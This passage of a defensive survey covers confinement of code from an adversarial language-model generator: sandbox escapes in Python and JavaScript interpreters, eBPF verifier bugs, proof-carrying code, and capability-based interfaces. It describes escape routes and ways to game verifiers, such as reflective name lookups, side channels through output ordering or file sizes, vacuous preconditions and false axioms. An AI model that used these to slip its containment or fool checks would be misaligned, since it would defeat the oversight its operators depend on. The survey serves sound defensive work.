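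Memory safety is not certain either. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* aims to fix every known soundness bug in the type system, each of which lets safe code break memory safety. The developers have left these bugs open because simple fixes would also reject valid programs. Better fixes depend on a new version of the compiler component that works out which operations a type supports, and the developers have scheduled some of the work for after 2026. Users have noticed the delay, and one forum thread has the title *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)?!*

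According to the Rust Project, these bugs are obscure and have rarely, if ever, affected production systems. Careful programmers are unlikely to write the strange code that triggers them, but an adversarial generator could do so deliberately, using the project's public tracking board to find the bugs.

A library can cause trouble even when it has no bugs. *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that Rust guarantees only the absence of *undefined behaviour*, which covers memory errors and unsynchronised access to shared data. Programs without `unsafe` code also have other useful properties, such as being unable to read another module's private fields or change data through a read-only reference. But a library can use `unsafe` code to break these rules and still count as correct Rust.

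Some of the researchers had built Sesame, a system that keeps sensitive data in the private field of a container, much as TACIT keeps it in a `Classified` value. They then wrote a library that converts any data, including private fields, to text. A sample application with no `unsafe` code of its own used the library to print a protected answer to a log. Miri, which looks for undefined behaviour, found none. Sesame can hide the data's address to prevent this leak, but that doubled the running time in small benchmarks, and it does not stop code from replacing the privacy policy with a weaker one.

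Tiffany and colleagues found ways to break the guarantees of seven such systems. In RedLeaf, an experimental operating system, a type from Rust's standard library was enough to do this. The type let a scheduler change a shared list through a read-only reference. If the scheduler crashed after removing a task from the list, the system could not restore the task, and the task never ran again.

Banning all `unsafe` code, including in libraries, would prevent these failures. But a survey the researchers cite found that more than half of the 500 most-used Rust packages call such code, even without counting the standard library. An operator could write a small library for the payroll program and forbid all others, although someone would have to check that library for more than memory safety.

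Compiling untrusted code is another risk. Rust packages can contain build scripts, which run on the host during compilation. Rust also has a documented feature that copies a file's contents into a program at compile time, so even a program with a single source file can include data that the compiler can read.

The Rust Project's *Security policy* assumes that source code and its dependencies are "fully trusted, reviewed and contain no malicious code". The project does not count attacks that work by compiling malicious code as vulnerabilities, and it decides case by case whether a soundness bug is one. A Rust forum user quoted in *TWiR quote of the week* says that Rust's checks are good at limiting accidents but are not a sandbox.

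An operator can still accept Rust from an untrusted generator by compiling it to WebAssembly in an isolated environment. The WebAssembly host then checks the compiled code, so confinement does not depend on Rust's type system.

### Filtering names in Python and JavaScript

In *reflective* languages such as Python and JavaScript, a running program can examine its own objects and look up code by name. If the host rejects any program that contains the word `open`, a program can join the strings `"op"` and `"en"` while it runs and look up the result. If the host blocks that too, the program can start from an object it is allowed to use and follow links to the object's class and then to other parts of the language's runtime.

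A filter can fail because it misses one of the routes to a dangerous function. NVIDIA gives the example of a filter that blocks Python's `os` module but misses `subprocess`, which can also start other programs. Permitted packages may also give access to both modules. Unlike a WebAssembly module, a Python program shares an interpreter with powerful functions that the filter must prevent it from reaching.

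Smolagents, Hugging Face's library for agents that write Python, runs the code in its own restricted interpreter by default. The interpreter permits only listed imports and limits the number of operations. An older Hugging Face guide, *Secure code execution*, describes the interpreter as designed for security but "not watertight".

GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes an escape through modules and functions that the interpreter had approved, which let attackers run any code on the host. In September 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reported another escape, caused by incomplete checks on the special attributes that Python objects use internally. An attacker could exploit it by using prompt injection to make the agent write malicious code. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) reported that the fix for this flaw was incomplete.

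Hugging Face's current reference page, *Python code executors*, warns that the local interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and directs users with untrusted code to a remote executor.

The automation platform n8n runs user-supplied scripts, whether or not a model wrote them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* describes one flaw in its JavaScript sandbox and one in its Python sandbox. Both came from gaps in the code that inspects a program's *syntax tree*, a structured representation of its text. More Python sandbox escapes followed in February, May and June 2026, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026), OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026). Another June advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026), describes a way to bypass the syntax-tree check itself.

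The damage the first Python flaw could do depended on where n8n ran the script. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) explains that an attacker could take over the whole n8n installation if the script ran in internal mode. The language filter also failed in external mode, but there the attacker's code ran in a separate container, which limited what it could reach.

The JavaScript library vm2 runs untrusted code in the same process as the application and separates the two with *proxies*, objects that intercept each operation. Its author, Patrik Simek, discontinued the project in 2023 after an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". Development has since resumed, but the maintainers expect researchers to find new escapes and recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

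GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes an escape involving WebAssembly on version 25 of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside browsers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) describes another through `SuppressedError`, a recent addition to JavaScript's error types. A proxy layer that covers every route in one version of a language can become incomplete when the language gains a feature.

### STELP's safe subset

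A host can also list what a program may do and reject everything else. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *STELP* at the bank Capital One. Their system parses a Python program into a syntax tree and checks it against a configurable subset of the language, with lists of permitted packages, built-in functions and tools. It then runs the program one statement at a time, with controls such as time limits. A separate service makes any calls to outside tools.

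To test STELP, the researchers took 164 short programs from HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, and had a language model insert faults into copies. After people removed unsuitable results, 470 unsafe programs remained, with faults such as endless loops and attempts to read a password file. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the safe programs. Meta's CodeShield, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

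These results support listing permitted operations rather than forbidden patterns, at least for ordinary faults. They are weaker evidence of how STELP would perform elsewhere, because the researchers chose its permissions to suit the safe programs in the same test. The model that inserted the faults worked from descriptions and examples of each type and did not search for gaps in STELP's rules.

STELP's restrictions delayed programs by a median of 0.19 milliseconds across 262 samples, although one program took 520 milliseconds longer. STELP also sends the generator an explanation of each rejection, and in the researchers' test the model repaired 90.2% of samples in fewer than two retries. As with ELBA's error messages, an adversarial generator could use these explanations to work out the rules.

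Hugging Face also built the smolagents interpreter to perform only predefined operations, but the July 2025 escape went through modules on its approved list. So an operator using STELP would have to examine what every permitted function can reach, not just what it normally does.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF lets a user load a small program into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in that program could crash the machine or expose all its memory, so a verifier checks every program before the kernel accepts it.

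The verifier calculates a range of possible values for each register. Suppose a program reads from an array with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. If the index could be anything from 0 to 255, the verifier rejects the program. If the program first keeps only the lowest three bits of the index, the range becomes 0 to 7 and the verifier accepts the read.

For this to be safe, the calculated range must always include the real value. If an instruction applies a function $f$ to a value between $l$ and $u$, and the verifier calculates the new range as $l'$ to $u'$, then it must ensure that

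$$l \le x \le u \;\Rightarrow\; l' \le f(x) \le u'$$

The flaw CVE-2020-8835 broke this rule. To find the possible values of the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit number, the verifier used the lower halves of the smallest and largest possible numbers as the new limits. In decimal, if a number lies between 1 and 11, both limits end in 1, so the same method would give 1 as the only possible last digit, even though the number could be 5.

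If a program subtracts 1 from that digit and uses the result as an index, the verifier calculates that the index is always 0, when it could be 4. The verifier would then accept a read beyond the end of a one-entry array. This kind of fault, called an *unsound range analysis*, can let a program in the kernel access memory outside its limits. Manfred Paul used this bug to gain administrator rights on an Ubuntu machine at the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest. The kernel's developers fixed it by removing the faulty calculation.

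Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues later built a tool that checks this part of the verifier automatically (*Verifying the Verifier*, 2023). The tool translates the kernel's C code into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a value that falls outside its calculated range. They checked 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, found new bugs in older ones, and proved that the range analysis in version 5.19 is sound. The proof does not cover the rest of the verifier or the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code.

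Linux once let ordinary users load some kinds of eBPF programs. Since version 5.16, released in January 2022, its default configuration has let only privileged users load them, partly because of attacks that exploit speculative execution. The verifier still protects the kernel from a privileged user's mistakes. But a host that used its own privileges to load a model's eBPF program would be relying on the verifier to stop a hostile author, and Linux no longer relies on it for that by default when the author is an ordinary user.

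Rex, a Rust-based alternative to eBPF, has a gap similar to those in the other Rust systems. Tiffany and colleagues found that Rex's check for functions that can leak resources covers only the submitted program, not the libraries it calls.

### A test for a security boundary

Before relying on a checker, an operator should find out whether its developers treat accepting a harmful program as a security flaw and patch it as one. Policies can differ within a single project. The Rust Project makes no such commitment for its compiler, but it does for its `regex` library, which searches text for patterns. If an untrusted pattern makes a search take more than linear time and the library's limits cannot prevent this, the project treats it as a vulnerability.

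When the Rust Project accepts a flaw as a vulnerability, it prepares a fix in private, looks for similar problems, reserves a public identifier and releases the fix with an announcement. An ordinary bug can wait years for a convenient solution, as the soundness bugs have. An operator who relies on the type system would have to follow the public list of soundness bugs and decide how to handle each one.

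Public vulnerability databases list escapes from the smolagents interpreter even though Hugging Face tells users not to treat it as a security boundary, so the databases cannot replace the developers' own policy. According to INCIBE, whoever reported the incomplete fix in March 2026 contacted the vendor early and received no response.

The operator needs another boundary around the program if the developers don't commit to treating escapes as security flaws. Even if they do, their record still matters. vm2's maintainers patch escapes as security flaws, but they expect to find more because of how JavaScript works. WebAssembly's designers also set out to contain malicious modules, but they gave those modules far fewer routes to the host. Scala's safe mode is too new to have much of a record.

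## Requiring a proof with each program

The eBPF verifier analyzes each program to establish that it is safe, and CVE-2020-8835 was a mistake in that analysis. A host can instead require the program's author to do the analysis and supply the result as a proof, which the host then checks. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this for machine code that untrusted parties load into an operating system's kernel, and called it *proof-carrying code*. The program's author can be a language model, because the check does not depend on who found the proof.

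### From a program to a formula

A *Hoare triple*, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, has the form $\{P\}\;c\;\{Q\}$. It means that if the precondition $P$ holds before program $c$ runs, and $c$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ holds afterwards.

Suppose the payroll company lets a generated program withdraw money from the account that pays salaries, and the balance must never become negative. With $b$ for the balance and $a$ for the amount, the triple is:

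$$\{\,b \ge 0\,\}\quad \texttt{if } a \le b \texttt{ then } b := b - a \quad \{\,b \ge 0\,\}$$

To turn this into a formula, the host starts from the postcondition and works backwards, using a rule for each kind of instruction:

- For $Q$ to hold after the assignment $x := e$, $Q$ with $e$ in place of $x$ must hold before it.
- For $Q$ to hold after `if` $t$ `then` $c$, there are two requirements. If $t$ is true, the condition that $c$ needs must hold. If $t$ is false, $Q$ must hold already.

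The assignment turns $b \ge 0$ into $b - a \ge 0$, and the `if` adds the two cases. The precondition has to imply the result for all values, which gives the *verification condition*:

$$\forall a, b.\;\; b \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; (a \le b \Rightarrow b - a \ge 0) \;\wedge\; (a > b \Rightarrow b \ge 0)$$

The proof is short. If $a \le b$, subtracting $a$ from both sides gives $0 \le b - a$. If $a > b$, the program does not change the balance, which is not negative by the precondition.

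If the generator leaves out the test, the verification condition becomes $b \ge 0 \Rightarrow b - a \ge 0$. This is false for a balance of 100 and a withdrawal of 150, so no proof exists and the host rejects the program.

The example uses ordinary integers, whereas Necula and Lee's rules use the processor's own arithmetic, modulo $2^{64}$. On a processor that stores the balance as an unsigned 64-bit number, $100 - 150$ gives $2^{64} - 50$, a very large positive number. Because an unsigned number is never negative, every program satisfies the postcondition $b \ge 0$, including the one without the test. A policy for such a processor would need a different postcondition, for instance that the new balance is no larger than the old one.

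### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee's procedure has five steps:

1. The host publishes a policy. It contains the procedure for computing the verification condition, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and the precondition that the host promises to meet when it calls the program.
2. The author writes the machine code, proves its verification condition, and sends the code with the proof.
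3. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received.
4. It checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
5. It runs the code as often as it likes, without further checks.

The third step stops a hostile author from attaching a proof about a different, harmless program. Changing the code usually changes the formula too, so the old proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe.

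Necula and Lee's first example is a kernel table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Page tables and address masking cannot express this rule, because the permission depends on a value in memory. In the policy, every load adds the demand that its address be readable, and every store adds the demand that its address be writable. If $r$ is the address of the tag, the kernel promises:

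$$\mathrm{readable}(r) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{readable}(r+8) \;\wedge\; \big(\mathrm{mem}[r] \ne 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{writable}(r+8)\big)$$

If a program tests the tag and writes only when the tag is not zero, the promise gives it the permission to write that it needs. The sample program had seven instructions and used some hand optimisations, such as loading the data before testing the tag. The host checked its proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

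The main experiment used packet filters, programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Linux's eBPF grew out of a language for such filters, called BPF. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language, with 8 to 47 instructions each. On a 175 MHz DEC Alpha, validation took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as BPF's interpreted ones, and about 25% faster than the same code under software fault isolation. For one filter, the time saved over fault isolation made up for the validation time after 28,000 packets, or about 28 seconds of traffic on the network they measured. A payroll program that runs once a month would never make up the validation time, but a delay of two milliseconds would not be noticeable.

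None of these filters contained a loop. With a loop, working backwards would never end, so the author has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop. For a program that adds up $n$ salaries $s_0, \dots, s_{n-1}$, with $t$ for the running total and $i$ for the number of records read so far, a suitable invariant is:

$$t = \sum_{j<i} s_j \;\wedge\; i \le n$$

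The verification condition then has three parts. The invariant must hold at the start, where $t$ and $i$ are both zero. One pass through the loop must preserve it. When the loop ends with $i = n$, the invariant must imply that $t$ is the sum of all the salaries. It is safe to let a hostile author write the invariant, because if it is false or useless, at least one of these parts has no proof.

Necula and Lee had to write their invariants by hand and considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the length of the program, so a host that accepts proofs from strangers should limit the proofs' size.

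In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula proved that the method is sound. If a program's verification condition is provable and the program starts in a state that meets the precondition, it reads only memory that the policy allows, and the postcondition holds if it finishes. Because the theorem covers every accepted program, it gives robust safety for whatever the policy states. The host has to trust the policy and the proof checker.

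### Types as the certificate

A certificate can also consist of types. Morrisett, Walker and colleagues (1998), in *From system F to Typed Assembly Language*, designed an assembly language with type annotations that a checker can verify. A later version for Intel processors, which Morrisett, Crary and colleagues describe in *TALx86*, includes this loop. It adds the numbers from `n` down to 1:

```
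body: {eax: B4, ebx: B4}
      add ebx, eax      ; add the number to the total
test: {eax: B4, ebx: B4}
      dec eax           ; next number
      cmp eax, 0
      jg  body          ; repeat while above zero
```

The braces after each label list the types the registers must have when execution reaches it, and `B4` stands for a four-byte integer. The checker assumes the registers have the types listed at `body`, then confirms that adding two integers is allowed and that the registers match the list at `test`. At the jump, it compares the registers with the list at `body`. If `ebx` could hold a pointer at that point, the checker would reject the program.

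These lists serve as loop invariants. Since they concern only types, a compiler can derive them from the types in the source program. Perconti's lecture notes, *From System F to Typed Assembly Language*, follow a program through a five-pass compiler in which each pass turns well-typed code into well-typed code.

Return addresses have types too. The annotation `ebp: {eax: B4}` means that `ebp` holds the address of code that expects an integer in `eax`. A program therefore cannot invent an address and jump to it, whereas an LFI program may jump anywhere within its own code. The host also checks types after compilation, so it rejects any unsafe code that a compiler bug produces. Java's verifier runs before the translation to machine code, so a bug in that translation can make verified code unsafe.

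At the end of the Intel example, one instruction copies the total into `eax` and another jumps to the return address. Without the copy, the function returns the loop counter, which is zero by then. The checker accepts both versions because the counter and the total are both integers. To guarantee the right total, a company needs a proof about values.

### Language models as proof authors

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, applied the idea to code completions. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions alongside the code and an automatic verifier checks them. Every function that accesses the file system has preconditions that express a safety property, such as "the file name contains no `..`". The generated code passes only if the verifier can prove that each call to such a function meets its preconditions.

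In a test on one task, GPT-4 had to write a function that appends a file name to the path of a documents folder. Its Python version joined the two without checking the name, so a name such as `../../etc/passwd` would have led out of the folder. Its first Dafny version passed the verifier and used about 3,350 tokens, but it does not check the name either. It copies the relevant conditions into its own preconditions, which require the caller to supply a safe name. If the caller is also verified, this requirement passes up to the code that first receives the name, and someone has to write a check there. If the caller is unverified, nothing enforces the requirement.

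The *formal confinement* prototype comes closer to Lampson's problem. The user supplies a precondition and a postcondition, and the model must deliver a program with a Lean proof that it meets them. The programs are in IMP, a tiny teaching language with variables, arithmetic, branches and loops. IMP has no files or system calls, so it easily satisfies most of Lampson's rules. The developers report that the model spends between 1.5 and 4.2 times as much effort on the proof as on the program, a ratio called the *verification burden*. This ratio leaves out the work of writing the two conditions, and programs with real side effects could take more effort to prove.

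A third design avoids written proofs. In the talk *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer proposed that an agent should never act directly. It should write its plan as a small logic program, which the host compares with the company's rules before running it. His example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for one dollar. The rules define which combinations of customer, model and price the dealer permits, and the plan defines which ones it would carry out. The plan is safe if the second set lies inside the first:

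$$\forall d.\;\; \mathrm{plan}(d) \Rightarrow \mathrm{allowed}(d)$$

An *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, looks for a deal in the plan that is not allowed. Here it finds the one-dollar sale, and the host rejects the plan. If no such deal exists, the plan may run. Meijer prefers this simple logic to Lean because the solver works without guidance. But the logic can express less than Lean can, and the solver becomes part of the trusted base. He gave no measurements of how often such plans pass.

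### Success rates in Lean

Better figures exist for CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in Lean. A model must turn an English description into a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation in 2025, no system completed more than one of the 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer models as agents that could search Lean's libraries and see its error messages:

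| Model | Program proved against a sound reference (78 problems) | Program proved against the model's own valid specification (157 problems) | CLEVER's full test (161 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 96.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 90.4% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% | 75.2% | 21.7% |

The first column matters most to an operator who writes the specification and leaves the rest to the generator. The second depends partly on the agents' judgement of which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's results. The figures in the third are low mainly because many of the hidden references were wrong.

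The problems come from HumanEval, so each needs only a single function. Larger programs may be much harder, and the models may have seen similar solutions in training. The rates also apply only to Lean. Sosso and colleagues list benchmarks for Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, but did not run their agents on those benchmarks. In Dafny, the verifier does most of the proving, so a model that does well in Lean could do better or worse there.

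Proofs in all three languages are about source code, so a compiler bug can still break the guarantee. Necula and Lee avoided this problem by proving facts about the machine code.

### Valid proofs that protect nothing

Even with a perfect checker, an adversarial generator can send a valid proof of something useless.

A proof can succeed trivially if the precondition is *vacuous*, meaning that no state can satisfy it. If the withdrawal program had the precondition $a \le b \wedge a > b$, the triple would hold for any code and any postcondition, because there would be no valid starting state to check. Kamran and colleagues tested for this by adding the line `assert false` to the generated function. If the verifier accepts that line, execution can never reach it and the precondition is contradictory. This test does not catch a precondition that can be satisfied but is never true when the host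 calls the program, such as "the payroll has no employees", so the host has to confirm that its own calls meet the precondition.

The author may also add an *axiom*, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Lean allows a file to declare new axioms, and one false axiom is enough to prove anything. False axioms can look harmless. Necula and Lee's rules include $e_1 + e_2 - e_2 = e_1$ in the processor's arithmetic, but only if $e_1$ fits into 64 bits. Without that limit, setting $e_1 = 2^{64}$ and $e_2 = 0$ gives $0 = 2^{64}$, and a generator could use this contradiction to prove any program safe. The host therefore has to fix the list of axioms in advance and reject proofs that depend on any others. It must also reject `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

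Most often, the specification is too weak. An empty list satisfies "the output is sorted" because it contains no two elements in the wrong order, so the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the elements of the input. The postcondition $b \ge 0$ has the same weakness. A program that pays the entire balance to a stranger satisfies it, and so does one that withdraws minus one million, which increases the recorded balance. A program that never finishes also satisfies it, because a Hoare triple only concerns runs that end.

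A correct specification can still leave the generator a choice it can exploit. Suppose the program must return a list of all employees, sorted by department. If one department has ten employees, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to order them, and all of them satisfy the specification. A hostile program could use the order to encode any whole-dollar salary up to about 3.6 million. The operator can prevent this by also requiring alphabetical order within each department, as long as no two names are the same.

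### The audit of CLEVER

Errors in specifications are common even when nobody is hostile. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80 problems, the author had made a mistake in writing the idea in Lean. In 15 of these, the author wrote "and" where the rule needed "if". For the payroll, the rule "if an employee is on unpaid leave, the salary is zero" would become "every employee is on unpaid leave and has a salary of zero". No program can meet that rule for a normal payroll, so anyone who attempts a proof will quickly find the error. Another 12 problems had errors in operator precedence, and in 21 the author had misread the English description.

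Errors that weaken a specification are harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. The three models produced valid proofs against 34, 33 and 24 of the others. Comparing two independently written specifications revealed far more of the errors.

That comparison can be vacuous as well. CLEVER treats specifications $P$ and $Q$ as equivalent if the same programs $f$ satisfy both on all inputs $x$:

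$$\forall f.\;\; \big(\forall x.\, P(f,x)\big) \Leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\, Q(f,x)\big)$$

If no program can satisfy either of two specifications, both are false for every program, so they count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

The models' own specifications had the opposite pattern of errors. Claude made almost no mistakes in Lean's notation, but most of its faulty specifications lacked a constraint, which a hostile program could exploit.

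### Who writes the specification

If the generator is adversarial, the operator has to write the precondition, the postcondition and the list of axioms, or obtain them from someone the generator cannot influence. The generator can write everything else, including the program, the invariants and the proof, because errors there only lead to rejection.

Meijer's design is vulnerable in its first step, which automatically translates the user's request into a formal specification. If a model does this after reading an attacker's text, the attacker may be able to weaken the specification before it reaches the solver. An operator who uses a model to draft specifications can at least test them against programs that ought to fail. For the withdrawal, these would include one that empties the account, one that does nothing and one that withdraws a negative amount. A correct program should also pass,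 which would show that the specification can be met.

Necula and Lee suggested letting a program's author propose a policy, which the host accepts only if it implies the host's basic requirements. A generator could then choose whatever policy suits its program, provided it also proves that the policy implies those requirements.

The work of writing specifications depends on what they cover. Kamran and colleagues let the user choose a safety property once and apply it to any number of tasks, so a rule such as "reads only the payroll folder" needs careful review only once. A specification of the correct result is different for every task. An operator who receives hundreds of different requests a day could enforce safety properties on every program, but would probably have to limit specifications of the correct result to the few programs whose errors would be serious.

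## Deciding what the program may call and what it may return

A program that comes with a valid proof, or passes a sound type checker, can still do anything its interface allows. If the host offers a function that runs any command, a hostile payroll program can send the company's files to a stranger without breaking any rule of its language.

### Three interfaces to one payroll

Suppose the host accepts one 32-bit integer as the answer and can give the program one of these:

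- `run(command)`, which passes a line of text to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands on Linux
- a handle to the directory `/payroll`, with permission to read and write
- `next_row()`, which returns the next name and salary from October's payroll

An honest program can compute the total with any of them. A hostile program gets very different powers:

| Interface | What it can read | What it can change | How it can get data out |
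|---|---|---|---|
| `run(command)` | every file open to the host's account, including stored passwords | the account's files; it can also start programs that keep running afterwards | any network connection the account can make, and the integer |
| Directory handle | everything under `/payroll`, such as old payrolls and bank details | all of those files, including Ann's salary | files left for other software to pick up, and the integer |
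| `next_row()` | October's names and salaries | nothing | the integer |

A read-only directory handle prevents the changes but still exposes every file. In Wasmtime, read-only permission covers any file or directory that the program can reach under the granted directory. The host can reduce the exposure by putting October's file in its own directory.

The operator can narrow `next_row()` too. Adding salaries doesn't require names, so the function could return only the salaries. The program could no longer look up the director by name, but it could still return the largest salary, which is probably the director's. A function that returned only the total would prevent that, but it would leave the generated program with nothing to compute.

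### What one allowed command permits

An operator who replaces the shell with a single harmless-looking command may still let the generated program run other programs. For example, `find` lists files, but its `-exec` option starts another program for each file it finds. If the generated program can choose the arguments to `find`, it can run anything the host's account can run.

Moon and Varshney write that a general shell function, or one that runs text as code, "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". If a program uses a shell function to run `find`, for example, a proof about the interface establishes only that the program called `find`. The command itself runs as native code, so checks on the program's language don't cover it. If a task needs a command, trusted code can set its arguments in advance and run it in a separate container without a network connection, so that the container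 determines what the command can do.

Functions can also have effects that their descriptions leave out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a file-writing tool that also reports the size of each write to a metrics service. A payroll program could leak the director's salary of 200,000 by using this tool to write a file of 200,000 bytes, since anyone with access to the metrics could read the salary from the file size. The paper proposes analysing a tool's code to list all its effects, and wrapping each effect in a small sandbox with a policy for that particular call.

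Functions can be dangerous in combination even when each is described accurately. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and then publish the project on GitHub. The user had asked for both steps. Asking for permission before each call is a weak defence, because people tire of the questions and may not understand what a command will do.

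### Passing, narrowing and revoking access

With capabilities, the operator starts from no access and adds what the task needs. The host might open October's file itself and give the program only this function:

```
file     = open("/payroll/october.csv", read_only)
active   = true
next_row = () => if active then parse(file.read_line())
                 else error
```

The program never receives `file`, so it cannot read the file in any other way. The host has turned a broad capability into a narrower one, which is called *attenuation*. TACIT's typed wrappers do the same for classified text.

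The variable `active` lets the host revoke access. When the host sets it to false, every copy of `next_row` stops working, including any that the program has passed to other code. The program keeps the salaries it has already read. If `next_row` also returned a handle to each employee's personnel file, the host would need a way to revoke those handles too.

Each version of WASI grants access differently. Under P1, a module can import the file functions but use them only on directories and files that the host opened for it at the start, so an operator cannot tell from the module which files it will get. Under P2, a component lists file access, networking and clocks as separate imports, which an operator can inspect before running it. P2 also requires programs to pass a network handle into each networking call. According to WASI, P3 drops that handle, and the host grants network access to the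 component as a whole. To keep part of a program offline, an operator can put it in a separate component without the network import.

### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, `SYSX`, so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had that permission.

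The compiler was a *confused deputy*. It had authority from both its user and its licence, but no way to specify which to use for a particular write. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, the directory `SYSX` did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and `SYSX` held other sensitive files besides the bills. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

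Hardy concluded that the compiler should hold a capability for the statistics file, and that the user should pass it a second capability for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file cannot pass a capability for it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give a Unix version in which a launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

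Every function the host offers is a potential confused deputy, because it runs with the host's authority on arguments from the program. If the host offers `save_report(name, text)`, a hostile program can overwrite the payroll file by passing its name. If the host instead passes a capability that writes only to one new report file, the program can't choose which file to write to.

Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that a program can still influence which of the deputy's capabilities the deputy uses. For example, `close_month(n)` might take a plain number and mark that month's payroll as final. A hostile program can pass 11 in October and close November early. They also prove that tracking which values the attacker has influenced, including through branches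 in the code, can rule out these attacks. In the payroll case, the host can simply determine the month itself.

### File paths and symbolic links

A program with a directory handle must still name the files it opens, and a name can lead out of the directory. In Unix paths, `..` means the parent directory. *Dot Dot Considered Harmful*, from the documentation of Google's Fuchsia operating system, explains that a program could use `..` repeatedly to turn access to one directory into access to the whole file system. Fuchsia's file servers therefore reject `..`.

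WASI allows `..` as long as the path never leaves the granted directory. WASI describes a way to enforce this by opening a path one part at a time and keeping a list of the directories entered so far. If the program has a handle to `/payroll`, three requests go as follows:

- For `2026/../october.csv`, the host enters `2026`, removes it from the list at `..`, and opens October's file.
- For `2026/../../keys`, the second `..` finds the list empty, so the host refuses.
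- For `/etc/passwd`, the host refuses at once, because the path does not start from the handle.

The host also refuses a path that leaves the directory and comes back, since its success would reveal that a directory outside exists.

A *symbolic link* is a file that redirects to another path. When the host reaches one, it applies the same rules to that path. It does this at the time of access, because another program may have created or moved the link since the last check. Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that checking the complete path beforehand is unsafe because an attacker can replace part of an approved path with a link just before the program opens it. Neil also warns that not all WASI implementations fully confine file access.

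Wasmtime had several flaws of this kind in 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026), a program allowed to change a directory but only read its files could bypass the read-only limit by opening a file with the option that empties it. OSV's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026) reports that programs could also bypass the limit by renaming files or creating *hard links*, which give a file a second name. Wasmtime did not compare the file permissions of the two directories involved, so a program could overwrite a file that it was only supposed to read. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let programs escape the directory they had been granted.

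Wasmtime's developers have fixed all three errors. Exploiting them did not require an invalid WebAssembly module, because they were in the host's file functions. A payroll program that can call only `next_row()` cannot exploit them, because it never supplies a path.

### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney propose *containment verification*, which means proving that the host's side of the interface enforces its policy whatever the model does. The proof represents the model as a function that has no body and returns a value of type `Action`. Since the verifier has no information about which value the function returns, the proof has to hold for every value of that type.

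For the payroll, the actions could be `ReadRow` and `Answer(n)`, with a policy that the host reads only October's rows and releases at most one answer. The proof uses two descriptions of the host. An abstract model $M$ records only how many rows the host has read and whether it has released an answer. A concrete model $I$ describes the real loop, including its open file and buffers. In either one,

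$$s \xrightarrow[\;a\;]{e} s'$$

means that in state $s$, action $a$ can cause the external event $e$ and lead to state $s'$. A policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ specifies which steps the operator permits. If the program sends a second `Answer`, the host can reject it, which counts as a step with no external effect.

The theorem has four premises:

1. Every step of $M$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_M$, for every possible sequence of actions.
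2. The starting states of $M$ and $I$ correspond.
3. If two states correspond, $M$ can match every step of $I$ with a step for the same action, with a corresponding event and a corresponding next state.
4. For each matched pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies $\Pi_M$, the concrete step satisfies $\Pi_I$.

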